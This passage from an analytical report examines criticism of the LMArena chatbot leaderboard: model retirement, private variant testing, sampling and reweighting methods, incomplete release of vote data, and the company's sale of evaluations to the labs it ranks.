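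If all four models stay to the end, D can make up for its early defeats. If D retires halfway, the final order is completely different. D's score then depends mostly on the task it is bad at. B and C rise because they never face D at its best. A falls because it misses its Task 2 battles against D, 80% of which it would have won.

The mechanism is sound, but the researchers chose extreme numbers. A drop from a 90% chance of winning to 20% equals more than 600 points on the Arena's scale, about 11 times the gap Hays and colleagues found between first and 20th place.

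Real votes provide some evidence that changing prompts were not reshuffling models on a large scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracks 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. Between January and August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, whereas large-scale reshuffling would probably have caused some drift. Voters became more likely to reject both answers, but this did not favour either model. However, an average over many pairs can hide changes in opposite directions, and the votes stop before the end of the period the critics studied.

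The second simulation tests how gaps in the network of battles affect the ranking. It runs 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths, from 1000 to 1450 points. The calculated ranking matches the true one when any two models can be paired, but it puts the bottom four in the wrong order when each model is paired with only a few others.

This happens because the program has to compare distant models through a few connecting battles. If only 25 battles link two groups of models, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 347/√25, or 69 points, however many votes there are within each group. A few lucky wins in those battles would lift one whole group above the other.

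The critics warn that so many retirements could break up the Arena's network of comparisons, but they don't show that this has happened. It seems unlikely as long as models retire at different times, because each new model is compared with existing ones that were themselves compared with earlier models. The comparison between a new model and one that left long ago may still be unreliable.

Comparisons between a company's old and new models have a related weakness. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that, across 1.8 million Arena votes, battles between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. If the old version is retired before the new one arrives, the two never battle, and the formula may understate the difference between them. This affects the size of the gap more than the models' order.

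Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) come closest to testing retirement on real votes, in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They found that removing influential models could broadly reorder the others, and they connect this with retirement. But they also deleted the removed models' past votes, which the Arena keeps. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that the top places can be fragile, since removing two carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. When models are that close, even a small distortion from retirement could affect their order.

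Nobody has yet shown that retiring models caused the Arena to rank its real models in the wrong order. In its published reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly but did not address either simulation. LMArena could test this directly by putting some retired models back into battles and checking whether their scores change.

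## What the Arena changed, and what it did not

### The five recommendations

The critics sent LMArena their recommendations before publishing *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and described five of them as urgent. Above all, they wanted to stop companies from withdrawing scores. Under their proposal, every variant that entered battles would keep a permanent public score, and companies would have to disclose how many variants they had tested before each launch.

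*The Leaderboard Illusion* also proposes a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. The limit would apply to each company rather than each model, because the Arena can't check what is running behind a company's API. With a limit of three per model, a company could describe 27 variants as nine different models and still test them all.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposed retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each licence group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source), so that all three groups would lose models at the same rate. But if open models are weaker on average, the Arena would keep some of them while retiring better proprietary ones.

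For sampling, they wanted the Arena to use the rule from its own founding paper. It picks each pair of models with a probability proportional to:

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has fought, and V measures how much the results vary. The difference is how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty about the pair's win rate. If two pairs have equally variable results, but one has fought 100 battles and the other 1,000, the rule is about 31 times as likely to pick the less tested pair next. New models would still appear often, because they have fought few battles. Highly ranked models would get no extra battles for being popular.

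Finally, the critics asked for a full list of removed models, including those the Arena no longer samples regularly. By October 2026 the Arena had done more to meet this request than any of the critics' others, but it had not adopted a cap.

| Recommendation | The Arena's rules in October 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| No withdrawal of scores | Providers can't stop the test of a public model, but can withdraw an unreleased one and keep its score private | Only for public models |
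| Public cap on private variants | Multiple variants allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Equal retirement across licence groups | The Arena may retire models, for example when a newer version exists; no quotas | No |
| Sampling that reduces uncertainty | "Typically uniform" for public models, with adjustments | Partly |
| Full list of removed models | Public list of models retired from battles | Largely |

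### Private testing under the new rules

In the mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena kept its promise to state openly that all providers may test several variants. That answers the complaint about an unstated policy, but it makes the practice official without limiting it. In its *FAQ*, Arena now presents the practice as a benefit to the public, arguing that AI companies test many variations privately anyway and that on the Arena everyone can take part.

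Arena's rules online in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, don't limit how many variants a company can test or require anyone to publish that number. The scores of unreleased variants stay private. Someone looking at the leaderboard therefore still can't tell whether a score belongs to a company's only candidate or to the best of 27.

After a launch, publishing the number of variants tested would let readers estimate how much of a score might be due to luck, and would reveal little about unfinished products. Companies could reasonably object to publishing every variant's score, since they don't want to reveal those products.

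The rules require every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. This is a loose restriction, because private variants can still be in up to 80% of battles and make up as much as 40% of all appearances.

The Arena has dealt more firmly with the problem that Llama 4 Maverick exposed, a high score for a model nobody could use. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a provider publish a score shortly before a model's release if visitors can already chat with the model on the site. The provider has to promise publicly to release the model within two weeks, confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it intends to release, and keep it accessible to the Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested.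 The October version adds that the release has to be global.

Under these rules, Meta would have had to release the chatty Maverick or lose second place. However, the written confirmation applies only to this early-release route, and the policy doesn't explain how the Arena would find out that two models served through an API were different.

### Retirement and sampling

LMArena had promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025 and now keeps one on GitHub. The list covers models "retired from battle mode", but it is unclear whether that includes models whose sampling rate has fallen to near zero, which the critics counted as silent retirements.

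The Arena's rules for retiring models have become looser. It now needs only one newer model in the same series instead of two, it has dropped the minimum of 3,000 votes, and it gives its reasons for retirement only as examples. The critics had complained that nobody could audit a term like "same series", and the Arena still doesn't define it.

The Arena's April 2026 policy gives public models a "typically uniform" chance of being sampled, with adjustments "such as increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". By October the Arena had deleted that example but kept the right to make adjustments. It may have stopped favouring leading models, or it may still do so without mentioning it. Uniform sampling would largely address the critics' complaint about public models, but the rule doesn't cover private variants.

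### Preliminary scores

In its April 2025 reply, LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. By the critics' count, this rule would have covered Meta's 27 variants but not Google's ten or Amazon's seven. The label would also have come off early, because a model listed with 2,000 votes from private testing would have had 4,000 by then, and its score would still have included half of any gain from luck.

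The Arena introduced the mark, which it calls "preliminary", on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mark applies to every model tested anonymously before release, however many variants the company entered, which is an improvement on what the Arena promised. But the Arena replaced the threshold of 2,000 fresh votes for removing the mark with "enough fresh votes", so outsiders can't check whether it removes the mark too soon.

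The minimum for listing a model has fallen from 2,000 votes to 1,000, though the Arena typically waits for more. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. The mark warns readers about this inflation but doesn't correct it, because the policy doesn't require the Arena to discard the votes from private testing.

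The Arena has discarded early votes at least once. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, for code, vision, documents and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had joined three of them on 10 June and the fourth on 15 June. The Arena gave no reason in its changelog. It threw out votes cast after the model was already on the leaderboards, so it did more than remove votes from private testing. The recalculation still shows that starting afresh is technically possible.

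Another early score, for OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-2, changed in May 2026, two weeks after the Arena listed the model. The new score reflected "Arena's full user base", which implies that the first came from only some users.

### What reweighting can and can't correct

Both 2026 policies contain a bold claim. Because of reweighting, Arena maintains, the scores "remain unbiased" no matter how it sets the sampling probabilities.

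On 23 July 2025, LMArena introduced the current method, which weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles occur. The weighting matters because real votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, so a model's score depends somewhat on which opponents it has met most often.

Suppose a model wins 70% of 900 battles against one opponent and 30% of 100 battles against another. Its raw win rate is 66%, but if both opponents count equally, it is 50%. Reweighting makes a similar correction inside the Bradley–Terry calculation. It also reduces precision: in this example, the 1,000 votes give an estimate only as precise as 360 votes split evenly between the two opponents would. LMArena acknowledged this when it announced the change, and warned of wider margins of error and more ties.

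If a model is retired before the mix of prompts changes, reweighting can't correct its score for the new prompts, because it has no battles on them. Reweighting also can't undo best-of-N selection, because the weights don't depend on how many variants a company tested. The claim about reweighting is roughly right for uneven sampling, but it doesn't address the critics' main complaint.

LMArena also changed how it screens votes. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and its filter for prompts that try to make models reveal their identity, which catches less than 4%. In September it began excluding people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

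The Arena had been turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May 2026 it started counting the votes from these battles. It found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its maker had also produced the earlier answers in the chat. Without a correction, that advantage would have helped companies whose models people already choose to chat with. The Arena disclosed both biases and added terms to its calculation to cancel them.

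### Did LMArena publish all the votes?

In the mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised to share "100% of the arena vote data used for the public leaderboard" from 1 July 2025, so others could reproduce the ranking. This promise went further than any of the five recommendations. The data would have let researchers test many of the disputed claims about retirement and sampling.

The dataset LMArena released that summer was much smaller. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 text conversations, collected between 17 April and 25 July. In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 openly released battle records, equal to about 0.3% of the votes. The 50 million may include votes that don't count towards any ranking. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026)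 put the total at just over 10 million in June. Even with that lower total, the released share would be about 1.5%.

LMArena doesn't appear to have kept its promise, and the promise was gone from the policy by April 2026. In the 2026 versions, the company commits only to releasing "a fraction" of the data but still claims that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". That is an overstatement, because outsiders can run the published code on a sample to see how the method works but can't recompute the actual scores.

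The 2026 policies also no longer include a limit on what providers receive. In mid-2025 LMArena shared at most 20% of the votes on an unreleased model with its maker. The policies now state only that Arena shares conversation data with these providers "to help them improve their models". A company that tests more variants can therefore still expect more data, which the critics had complained about.

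### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

The Arena began as a university project funded by gifts. SiliconANGLE (2025) named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google's data science platform Kaggle and Together Computer among the donors. In April 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, the team announced it was starting a company. LMArena promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", and said it hadn't fully worked out the business model.

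Investors kept funding the Arena despite the dispute. SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025) gives the valuation for the first round, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the valuations for the later rounds.

| Funding round | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million |
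| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

LMArena makes money by selling evaluations, including to the labs on its leaderboard. It announced the service in *New Product* in September 2025. Customers get detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena users, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. Annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web. The chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that customers pay for what they use, so this is not steady subscription income.

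In the TechCrunch podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, Arena's founders were asked whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. TechCrunch called the ranked companies Arena's "backers", but none of these three is among the investors Arena has named. Their money presumably comes mostly from purchases from Arena. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, the research firm Sacra says the risk comes from the same labs paying for private tests and competing on the public leaderboard. Sacra thinks even the appearance of bias could hurt Arena, because the business depends on trust in the ranking.

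LMArena responds that it evaluates all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". When it launched the service, it also promised to reserve a sizable portion of sampling for public and open-source models, and to offer flexible prices to non-profits and makers of open-weight models. It has a strong reason to keep its word, since a high rank is of little use to a lab if everyone believes the lab bought it. Visitors cast the votes, and there is no evidence that payment has changed any model's score.

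But a company can favour its customers without changing any votes. The Arena decides how many variants it can test, and when a preliminary score has enough fresh votes. Private tests share a limited supply of battles, and a customer with a guaranteed delivery time may well get them sooner than a lab that pays nothing. The cap is also harder to adopt than it was in April 2025, when LMArena did not sell this service. If customers pay by use, a cap of three variants per company could reduce Arena's revenue.

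Even a sensible change of method can now look suspicious. In June 2026 the company launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out longer tasks. One of its scores measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. On 30 September the company changed the score to reward getting things right the first time. It noted that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections, which the old score did not reward. The makers of those models are likely to be among the company's best customers. Arena published its reasons for the change and promised to release past scores recalculated by the new method.
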